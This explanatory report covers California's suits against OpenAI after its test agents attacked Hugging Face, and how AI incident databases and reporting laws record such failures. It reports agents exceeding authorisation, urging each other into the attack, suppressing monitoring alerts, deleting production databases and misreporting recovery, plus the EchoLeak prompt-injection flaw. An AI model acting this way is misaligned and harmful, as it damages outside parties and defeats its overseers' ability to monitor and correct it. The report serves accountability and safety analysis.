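In November the advocacy group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a SpaceX AI company. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which lists Irreplaceable Education Fund as the first plaintiff, asks for a court order instead of money. Private plaintiffs can use this California law only if they have lost money or property themselves. Hugging Face is not one of the four plaintiffs, so the defendants may first challenge their right to sue. The organisations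 can cite a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that a group may qualify by diverting staff time and resources to deal with the conduct it complains about.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not face that obstacle. On 16 November he sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants a judge to make the company change its practices, give up any profits from the risky ones, and pay civil penalties (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

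### Testing as a public nuisance

In California a public nuisance is something that harms people's health, or interferes with their comfort or the free use of their property, and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The standard examples are a factory's fumes and a blocked road. A public authority can ask a court to have the nuisance stopped or cleaned up, which lawyers call abatement. To win, the state will have to prove that:

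- OpenAI created the harmful condition or helped to create it
- the condition affects a considerable number of people
- the interference is substantial
- it is also unreasonable, meaning roughly that the harm outweighs the usefulness of the activity
- OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in bringing it about

In its postmortem, OpenAI largely concedes the first point for the July attack. It is much harder to show that enough people were affected, because the attack damaged one company and a few others, while smoke can affect a whole neighbourhood. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the danger extends to practically anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection. It adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' experiments. The claim becomes strong if a judge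 accepts that a risk spread across the internet is itself an interference, but courts usually require more than the possibility of future harm before they call something a nuisance.

The state therefore emphasises OpenAI's recent admission to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. That many incidents look more like a continuing condition than one bad week in July does. But the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each incident was. Opening a forbidden web page and breaking into a hospital's computer systems might each count as one incident. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to supply the details needed to interpret the number.

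California courts have applied nuisance law very broadly before. In 2017 an appeal court largely upheld a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes decades earlier, and the companies later settled for $305 million. The state had to prove that they knew the paint was dangerous when they promoted it. OpenAI's knowledge should be easier to prove because, according to the complaint, it has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. But most of the harm alleged against OpenAI has not happened, whereas the lead paint was already in many homes.

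The unreasonableness test in nuisance law suits this case well. In a negligence trial, the court would decide whether OpenAI took proper care in July. A court hearing a nuisance claim can also weigh the value of the testing against the danger it creates for strangers, which is close to the ethicist's question of whether the activity was justified. OpenAI can reasonably answer that somebody has to find out what a model can do before the public gets it. The state needs to show only that running the tests this way imposed a danger the public should not have to bear, even if the tests are valuable.

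### Unfair competition and what OpenAI promised

California's unfair competition law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks some other law. To prove that a practice is "fraudulent", the state has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public. Unlike in ordinary fraud, the state doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anybody relied on the statements and lost money.

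The state mainly argues that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it was using a flawed environment that nobody was watching properly. Deception is the easier of the two claims to prove, just as it is in the eight states' suits over ChatGPT. OpenAI may reply that it was describing its general approach, but that would be more persuasive if the unmonitored test had involved something less dangerous than hacking.

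The law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted every admitted loss of control as one violation, the maximum would be a little over $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements by how many people received them. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, in a case about pelvic mesh implants, by counting each deceptive communication separately.

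Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI itself:

| What OpenAI disclosed | How the state uses it |
|---|---|
| It tested models with fewer safeguards than its public products have | OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections |
| Staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack | OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped |
| In October, that agents in use inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts | The models conceal misbehaviour |
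| In November, that more capable models are harder to supervise | The danger will grow |
| Over 80 losses of control in testing | The July attack was not an isolated event |

California's rules of evidence let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements against it, but they don't let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence or other culpable conduct. OpenAI's list of new safeguards is therefore better protected than its account of what went wrong, which could affect how candid its next postmortem is. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the postmortem it published the same day, it says that they "should have". An engineer might not notice the difference, but it can matter legally because "should" comes close to admitting a failure of duty, while "could" only describes what was possible.

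The state is less satisfied with what OpenAI has told it privately. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. He also said that the suit seemed to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

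There is good evidence for the second statement. Anthropic and Meta both said after the July attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. In May 2026, before the attack, METR published accounts of 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions. But this helps OpenAI's defence less than it might seem, because if every lab knew that agents behave like this, OpenAI could foresee it too. American courts have also held, since a 1932 case about tugboats that went to sea without working radios, that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. That was a negligence case, but the same reasoning should apply to whether a nuisance is unreasonable.

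### The dispute over "rogue"

California's complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as a science-fiction fantasy. It says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a faulty environment without proper oversight. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission had made a similar point in September about companies that describe their tools as out of control. On this view, calling an AI "rogue" is an excuse, because it blames the machine for the harm and leaves out the people who trained it to win by any means, gave it impossible tasks and left it unwatched.

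Other critics worry about the opposite mistake, that people who describe the incident as ordinary corporate carelessness will miss what was new, namely that the agents organised themselves and carried out an attack nobody had ordered. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued soon after the attack that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications. The LessWrong essay faults OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic and fixable with better procedures. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three outside investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

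The two camps disagree partly because they use "rogue" differently. The agents were rogue if the word means that no human directed the attack, but not if it means that no human could have prevented it. OpenAI had three sets of warnings before the attack and monitors it could have switched on, so there was no responsibility gap.

The agents' own contribution is just as well documented. One agent wrote that using Hugging Face's systems was "arguably unauthorized" and went on helping. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code there until a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. Others refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, though many of the rest may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to ethics. Agents can persuade each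 other to misbehave and mechanical parts can't, so a safety inspector who treated these agents like faulty parts would look for the wrong things.

A less capable or less persistent model would probably have stayed inside the same poorly monitored environment, and a well-monitored test would probably have stopped this model. The agents' behaviour and OpenAI's choices were therefore each but-for causes. Both score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's scale, and neither reduces the other's contribution. Only the people can bear moral responsibility, according to Porter and colleagues, but an explanation that leaves out the agents is incomplete.

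California's own argument depends on the allegation in its complaint that OpenAI's models do not behave predictably and often take deceptive and destructive actions to finish a task. The more dangerous the agents were, the more care OpenAI owed, and the more serious its failure to watch them. The state therefore has good reason to drop its scorn for the science fiction and describe the agents as frighteningly as the evidence allows. It can still call the attack foreseeable, because a company may foresee that its agents will attack somebody without knowing whom or how.

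The strongest moral criticism of OpenAI, narrower than either camp's, is that it ran the test without monitoring the agents' reasoning. The company had a good reason to remove some safeguards, because a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to. But monitoring would not have lowered the agents' scores, so leaving it out put outsiders at risk without improving the test. Hugging Face, like Elaine Herzberg, had not agreed to take part in a test.

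Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives within days of learning who was responsible. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack so that others in the industry could study them. Kiener's idea of answerability would lead us to expect the second request. Hugging Face published its own technical account on 29 July and waited another four weeks for OpenAI's.

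### What each account would change

OpenAI's engineers have produced the most specific remedies and the fastest, as Uber's did. Their plan's weakness is its heavy reliance on monitoring. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which suggests that some models can already interfere with the safeguard meant to catch them. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. Written instructions failed as a safeguard at both Replit and PocketOS.

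A court could make OpenAI's promises binding. At present the company can relax the 30-minute rule whenever the rule is inconvenient, and outsiders might not find out. A judge could order it to keep the rule, report each loss of control and let independent experts check. Judges can require a company to do what it has told the public it does. They are poorly placed to decide how to build a secure test environment, but the state has not asked the court to do that. Lawsuits can be slow, however. The lead paint case took 19 years from filing to settlement, and OpenAI had released new models within four months of the attack.

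The moral argument implies that if everyone with a computer on the internet is at risk, one company's staff should not decide by themselves how much risk is acceptable, or how fast to build models that increase it. Neither OpenAI nor a court can make that change alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said during the August pause that it was important to develop ways to coordinate the pace of AI development across companies and countries. A company that slows down alone lets its rivals catch up, which gives it a reason to want coordination but also a reason to resume its earlier pace.

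Incidents that came to light after July strengthen the case for remedies that cover more than OpenAI, because some involved Anthropic's models and even a complete victory for California would bind only OpenAI. California's complaint mentions unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information. The private suit lists an attempt on a university's digital library. It also lists incidents in which Anthropic's models made a false report to the Philadelphia police and accessed vote-count data that Georgia kept behind a paywall. Some of these incidents may have happened before the Hugging Face attack and surfaced only when companies searched their records, so they do not show that OpenAI's new safeguards failed.

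## How incident databases and reporting rules record a failure

OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control means little without a description of each one. Several public databases collect descriptions of AI failures, and laws in Europe and California require some companies to report theirs. The fields that designers choose for a database or reporting form largely determine what kind of analysis the records can support. A field for the alleged developer helps a lawyer, but an engineer trying to prevent another deletion would rather know what permissions the agent had.

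### Four databases and their fields

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, held more than 1,200 incidents by 2025, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played a part. Editors use a but-for test to decide whether the system played a part, then record the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the products involved, much as a lawyer would at the start of a complaint. The core record has no field for why the system failed.

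Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented it. If a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, editors can record the event, but if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, they usually can't. Built-in safeguards that work therefore tend to go unrecorded, although engineers could learn from them.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) separates incidents, which involve actual harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm, but nobody checks whether the harm happened. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor takes events from news reports and uses language models to classify them. If the articles about an event get different labels, the monitor uses the most common one. Another model writes a summary from three articles and adds labels for the type of harm, its severity,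 the industry and the people affected.

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository comes closest to the ethicist's interests. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition of an incident, which covers a public event that "causes or potentially causes harm". AIAAIC also covers controversies and emphasises wider effects such as lost jobs, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). It can therefore include a dispute over whether anyone should use a system at all, even if no accident has happened.

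The MIT AI Risk Repository runs a tracker that adds labels to the AI Incident Database's records. It rates severity across ten types of harm and gives a confidence level for each classification. Its "causal" labels are very broad.

| Database | What qualifies | Parties recorded | Causes recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | Alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties | Optional labels |
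| OECD monitor | Reported harm, or a plausible risk of it | Affected groups | No separate field |
| AIAAIC | A public event that causes or could cause harm, or a controversy | Operator of the system | No required field for the mechanism |
| MIT tracker | Same as the AI Incident Database | Same as the AI Incident Database | Human or AI; intended or not; before or after deployment |

The AI Incident Database hosts a more detailed scheme for technical causes, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, which marks each cause as "known" or "potential". It hosts several schemes on the principle that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody has applied any of them to every record. The database's own totals for an older field, which distinguishes harm from a near miss, cover only about 100 incidents. Optional fields on causes are therefore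 a poor basis for comparing failures.

### Three failures in two databases

The records of two database deletions by AI coding tools show how much an incident database's choice of fields and editors matters. The AI Incident Database lists the Replit deletion as *Incident 1152*, and the OECD lists it as *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). The AI Incident Database lists the PocketOS deletion as *Incident 1469*, and the OECD lists it as *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

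| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Replit: certainty | The agent "reportedly" deleted the data | Deletion stated as fact |
| Replit: recovery | The agent wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible | "Permanent data loss" |
| Replit: cause | AI, unintentional, lack of capability or robustness | "Malfunction and misuse" |
| PocketOS: cause | The agent used a token with broad permissions to delete a Railway volume | The agent's "autonomous decision", after it misinterpreted a task |
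| PocketOS: who was affected | PocketOS and its car-rental customers | A business in the real estate and IT industries, and consumers |

The OECD incident monitor's entry on Replit wrongly describes the data loss as permanent, since Jason Lemkin got his data back. The monitor's software writes each summary when it adds the event, so an early mistake can easily go uncorrected. The software probably labelled PocketOS as real estate because it interpreted "rental" as property rental.

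The AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS shows that the token had too much power, so a reader might check their own tokens. The OECD's entry mentions neither the token nor Railway, so the obvious conclusion is that somebody should build a better model. Neither database's summary of the Replit deletion mentions that testing and live use shared one database, which was the main thing Replit changed.

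The AI Incident Database mistakenly lists some products as their own developers. Its record of Adam Raine's death lists "OpenAI, GPT-4o and ChatGPT" as having developed and deployed the system (AI Incident Database, 2025). It also lists the Replit agent among the agent's own developers. Air Canada similarly confused a company with its software in the case it lost. Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to put products in a separate field, and they rank correcting old records that break this rule as a high priority.

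Adam's death also shows how one event can become several. The AI Incident Database has one record of it, dated to the day he died, with eight news reports attached. The OECD has at least three entries:

- the OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), from August, when his parents sued
- the OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), from November, when OpenAI replied in court
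- the OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026), from April, when his mother was campaigning for new laws

Under the OECD's methodology, one case can be split across several entries, because the monitor adds articles to an event for four days and later coverage is likely to start a new one. Successive ChatGPT entries also state the allegations with more certainty, without any new finding by a court. The title of the first contains "allegedly". In the second, the software's explanation for one article treats the lawsuit as confirming that ChatGPT played a "pivotal role", though a lawsuit cannot confirm its own allegations. The summary of the third presents ChatGPT's encouragement of self-harm as fact.

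### Linking repeated failures

To prevent a recurrence, someone has to notice that two failures share a mechanism. The AI Incident Database's closest link between incidents is the "variant", a separate incident with the same AI system and substantially similar causes and harms. A robotaxi that makes the same mistake twice fits this definition, but the two deletions don't. PocketOS used a different agent from Lemkin's, so the second deletion got its own incident number. Editors can still mark incidents as related, and they have linked the Replit record to a case in which Google's Gemini command-line tool reportedly deleted a user's files.

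The clearest warning for PocketOS was a post by a Railway customer who had lost data through the same command. The post would not qualify as an AI incident because it did not mention AI, but an engineer would still want it next to the PocketOS record.

Software can already do part of the linking. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) trained models to match news reports to incidents in the AI Incident Database, using 3,805 reports of 815 incidents. The best model placed the right incident among its top three suggestions 98 per cent of the time, while a standard keyword method did so 58 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave the model only titles, its score fell to 77 per cent.

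That is impressive, but the model was matching reports to the incident they described. Two articles about the same deletion share names, dates and quotations, while reports of two deletions with the same cause may share very few words. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook causal mechanisms. The suggestions on the Replit page show how badly similar wording can work for finding incidents with the same cause. They include a photo service that labelled Black people as gorillas, a security robot that fell into a fountain, and YouTube's mistaken ban of a chess channel.

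### Schemes that record mechanisms

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start from the possible causes of an agent's failure and work out what information is needed to test each one. Their framework draws on methods from aviation and on Leveson's work.

| Type of factor | What it covers | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code connecting the model to its tools | Technical documentation, change logs and logs from that code |
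| Context | The task, the available tools and the information the agent receives | Users' prompts, outside content, and each tool's permissions and errors |
| Cognitive | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice | The agent's written reasoning, responses and actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe faults in what the agent does, without assuming that it has a human-like mind. At PocketOS, Cursor's failed guardrails were a system factor and the token was a contextual one. If the agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging, it made an error of understanding. The reasoning it wrote before the deletion would be the best evidence of whether it made this assumption.

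The researchers give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to detect that the instructions were malicious or had detected this and followed them anyway. Those two errors probably need different fixes. Microsoft had repaired the flaw, but outsiders could not judge the repair without the logs and a description of the change.

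Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to identify the exact version of the system and the tools it used, with private details removed from the logs. Companies would keep the full logs for investigators. Keeping full logs conflicts with privacy and with current practice. When the researchers wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Thirty days is short for a legal dispute, since the Raines sued more than four months after Adam died. Full logs can also mislead, because a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its action. Training that penalises a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating.

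*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of public cases disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026, narrowed down from 602 candidates found in 17 kinds of source. Each record needs a source and a supporting quotation. The required fields include who acted, how independently the agent was working, what started the event, which safeguards existed and whether a real party suffered harm. If the source doesn't give the information, the curators mark the field as unknown.

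| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported to or by a vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

The registry counts the Replit deletion as real harm but not EchoLeak, because no customer is known to have lost data through EchoLeak. A single total of "incidents" that included both would mix an actual loss with a demonstrated weakness.

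Kumar and colleagues' most useful finding is that InjecAgent, a test of agents' security, doesn't cover failures without an attacker, such as the Replit deletion. They compared the test with the registry and found that all 1,054 of InjecAgent's cases involve an attacker's hidden instructions. An agent could pass every case and still delete a company's database when no one is attacking it. The comparison covers only one test, which its designers built for attacks, but developers can use it to see what else to test.

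The registry's weakness is missing information. Its sources do not show how the safeguards performed in 390 of the 487 records, and the agent's level of access to tools is unknown in every record. A better form would not fill these gaps, because companies have not published the facts. The labels also need some caution, because one person assigned or settled them and the second reviewer could see that person's answers while checking them. The researchers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

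### What companies must report

Regulators can require companies to report information they would not otherwise publish. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, and for the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing systemic risk.

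California's SB 53 covers only developers of frontier models, meaning the largest and most capable ones. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

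| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, to national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | Originally August 2026 |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Providers, to the EU AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |

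Under SB 53, a company has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Europe, the start date in the table for high-risk systems may change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main rules for them, in some cases until August 2028. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 2027 and uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version of the act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

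The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closest of these rules to requiring an engineer's account. Ezell and colleagues quote the third draft, which committed signatories to report the "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis". The final version of July 2025 kept the root cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues found that the EU had not explained how to conduct one. Leveson's objection to root causes especially applies here because the company itself decides where to stop. It could trace a failure to a flaw in training without explaining why its managers had missed the warnings.

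SB 53's categories cover a much narrower range of failures than the public databases do. Neither Adam Raine's death nor the two deletions would clearly fit any of them. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would probably have to fit the fourth category, and OpenAI could dispute whether its agents had deceived the company. OpenAI later found that agents could suppress monitoring alerts, which fits that category better if the behavior increased catastrophic risk enough.

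The public will not see most of these reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that no EU body has a mandate to combine or publish the reports, and that the two American laws do not require public disclosure. SB 53 exempts reports from California's public records law, though the state must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, especially now that California is using OpenAI's own publications against it in court. But it also prevents other companies from learning from the details, so a confidential report from Replit would not have helped PocketOS.

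A company can report an incident only if it notices it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38 per cent of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it.

As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports. Rules for particular products can still require reports of some AI incidents, as the American crash-reporting rules did for Cruise.

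### Why counts are not rates

With so little official data, people turn to the public databases to find out whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating the databases' counts as safety rates. They expect the databases to overrepresent rich countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to underrepresent harm inside private organisations. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sensibly treats the monitor's data as a measure of media coverage.

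Even specialist sources skew an incident database's figures. In the Agent Incident Registry, 24 per cent of the records in which a generative AI agent acted involved real harm. When Kumar and colleagues removed the largest source, a research website, the figure rose to 31 per cent. The registry's apparent link between autonomy and harm also depends on how events became public. Harm occurred in 8 per cent of these records for simple assistants and 54 per cent for fully autonomous agents, but many of the records on assistants came from researchers who found a flaw before anyone exploited it. After Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue for how each event became public, the shares for the four levels of autonomy were 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent, with no clear trend.

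Mengesha and colleagues explain that a rising incident count can mean more reporting, more use of AI or more harm per use. They propose estimating harm and exposure separately, then dividing harm by exposure. If harm doubles while use triples, harm per use falls by a third. They would classify that as "mitigating", which describes the technology fairly but doesn't reflect the doubling in the number of people hurt.

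The AI Incident Database had two records for 2024 and twelve for 2025 of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. This is a sixfold increase in records, but the twelve records represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations. Nearly all of these came from three broad records, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. A count of records gives that one the same weight as a record of one teenager's death.

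## Evidence on which inquiries prevent repetition

Sidhu and colleagues point out that collecting incident reports does not by itself reduce risk. Somebody has to use the reports to make a change that works. To find out whether an inquiry helped, a researcher would compare the incidents that followed it with those that would have happened without it. Almost nobody has done this for AI. The best evidence comes from aviation and medicine, but much of it measures intermediate outcomes, such as whether anyone adopted a recommendation, instead of recurrence (a later incident with the same mechanism).

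### Accident investigation in aviation

The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, cannot order anyone to make changes. It sends each recommendation to the organisation best able to act on it and tracks progress until it closes the file. In 2019 the NTSB said that recipients act favourably on more than 80 per cent of its recommendations. Its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a figure between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent for every year from 1988 to 2008.

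Roggow (2025) got a much lower figure in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* by following only the 187 aviation recommendations that the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019.

| Status at the end of January 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Closed after acceptable action | 80 |
| Closed after unacceptable action | 29 |
| Still open | 69 |
| Reconsidered or no longer applicable | 9 |

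Recipients had therefore adopted 43 per cent of the batch after at least five years. The share may still rise, because the NTSB was satisfied with the response so far on 55 of the 69 open recommendations. If recipients complete all 55, the share will reach 72 per cent.

Adoption is also slow. The closed recommendations had taken an average of 1,381 days, nearly four years. Urgent ones can go much faster. When the NTSB asked for a ban on open-door passenger flights with harnesses that people could not quickly release, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued one three days later. But the NTSB repeated a recommendation on safety management systems for smaller commercial operators seven times before an FAA rule satisfied it in 2024. The Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism's *Up in the Air* attributes such delays to costs and competing priorities.

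None of these figures measures how many accidents the recommendations prevented. A recipient can adopt a useless recommendation or reject a good one. But a recommendation that nobody adopts prevents nothing, so the adoption rate limits how much the investigations could have achieved through formal advice.

Investigators who wait for accidents also learn about hazards late. In December 1974 a Boeing 727 hit a ridge while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The NTSB recommended a national reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*,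 reports grew from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year.

That growth is good evidence that pilots trust the system, but it does little to show that the system prevents accidents, since air traffic grew too and airlines adopted many other safety measures in the same decades. *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026) argues that voluntary reporting works only if people believe a report will lead to something. The Railway customer who posted about a lost database eleven days before the PocketOS deletion got a reply explaining that the software worked as documented. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

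### Hospitals where the same events came back

Hospitals borrowed root cause analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they use it often enough for researchers to check whether the same events happen again. In *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017) studied all 302 analyses that a large American teaching hospital carried out from 2001 to 2008. Surgical teams kept leaving sponges and other objects inside patients throughout those years, although the hospital analysed every case. Wrong-site surgery and medication errors also recurred.

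The researchers blame the quality of the solutions. Safety engineers prefer to design a hazard out, then to guard against it, and only as a last resort to warn people about it. The hospital's teams mostly proposed the last of these. Training made up 20 per cent of the proposed solutions, process changes 19.6 per cent, and reminders of existing policy 15.2 per cent. After a sponge was left inside a patient, the team concluded that the counting policy was effective as written, "despite this occurrence", and proposed to re-emphasise it at a staff meeting.

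Teams proposed solutions in only 106 of the 302 cases. The hospital's procedure probably contributed to the low number, because each team had to decide whether staff had met the standard of care, as a court does in a negligence suit. One of the permitted answers was "standard of care met, no action needed". That conclusion makes sense to a lawyer, who has no claim without a breach, but to an engineer it is a mistake, because an injury that happened while everybody met the standard suggests that the standard or the equipment needs changing.

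The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that the analyses achieved nothing, since there might have been more retained sponges without them. It also covers only one hospital and does not establish which solutions the hospital carried out. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) reports estimates from elsewhere that hospitals implement 45 to 70 per cent of the actions they plan.

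Peerally and colleagues argue from published research rather than new measurements, but their main example shows how an inquiry can fail even when a hospital acts on it. A surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. Investigators found that an assistant had brought a second lens into the operating room and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol making the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, ran training and put up a poster. A year later, another patient got the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it. The protocol had moved the task to a different person without making the wrong lens harder to pick up.

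England's health service has since abandoned root cause analysis as its standard method. NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) tells hospitals to look for several interacting factors instead. It also advises them to spend money on improvement rather than another investigation when they already understand a type of incident well. The American hospital would have done better to follow that advice after its first few sponge incidents. It is still unclear whether English hospitals now repeat fewer incidents.

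The new approach includes rules about language. NHS England's *Patient safety incident investigation* (2022), which advises against the word "cause", also tells investigators not to rank contributory factors, because readers may take the ranking as a division of blame. Yet it describes a factor as contributory if the incident would probably not have happened without it, which is the test lawyers call "but-for". The change of wording may make staff more willing to talk, but someone still has to choose what to fix first. NHS England handles this by ranking findings by the future risk they pose.

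### Malpractice suits and the quality of care

Lawyers argue that liability prevents harm because people take more care when carelessness is expensive. The largest test of this also comes from medicine. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), Mello, Frakes and colleagues reviewed 37 studies, which typically compared places or periods where doctors' risk of being sued differed.

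| Outcome | Studies finding no association with liability risk | Studies finding some evidence of one |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of childbirth | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside childbirth | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures of quality | 7 | 5 |

Some studies appear in more than one row. Most found no association between greater liability and better care, and where one appeared, the evidence for it was usually limited.

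Deterrence might be weak in medicine because insurers pay most of the damages, premiums often depend more on a doctor's speciality than on the doctor's record, and most patients injured by negligence never sue. A verdict like the one against Tesla puts more direct pressure on a company that controls the design of every unit it sells. The studies also compare more liability with less, so they do not show what would happen if patients could not sue at all, and they do not support abolishing liability. They do undermine the assumption that a larger award will produce a proportionately safer product.

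### What a completed recall proves

A regulator can demand a repair without waiting for a jury's verdict. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA, after reviewing 956 crashes, found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger controls against misuse, mostly by a software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 per cent, had received it.

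That is nearly perfect by the usual measure of a recall, but in April 2024 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) gives two of the agency's reasons. At least 20 crashes had involved cars with the update, and testers who covered the camera found no difference between updated and older software in how the warnings to the driver began.

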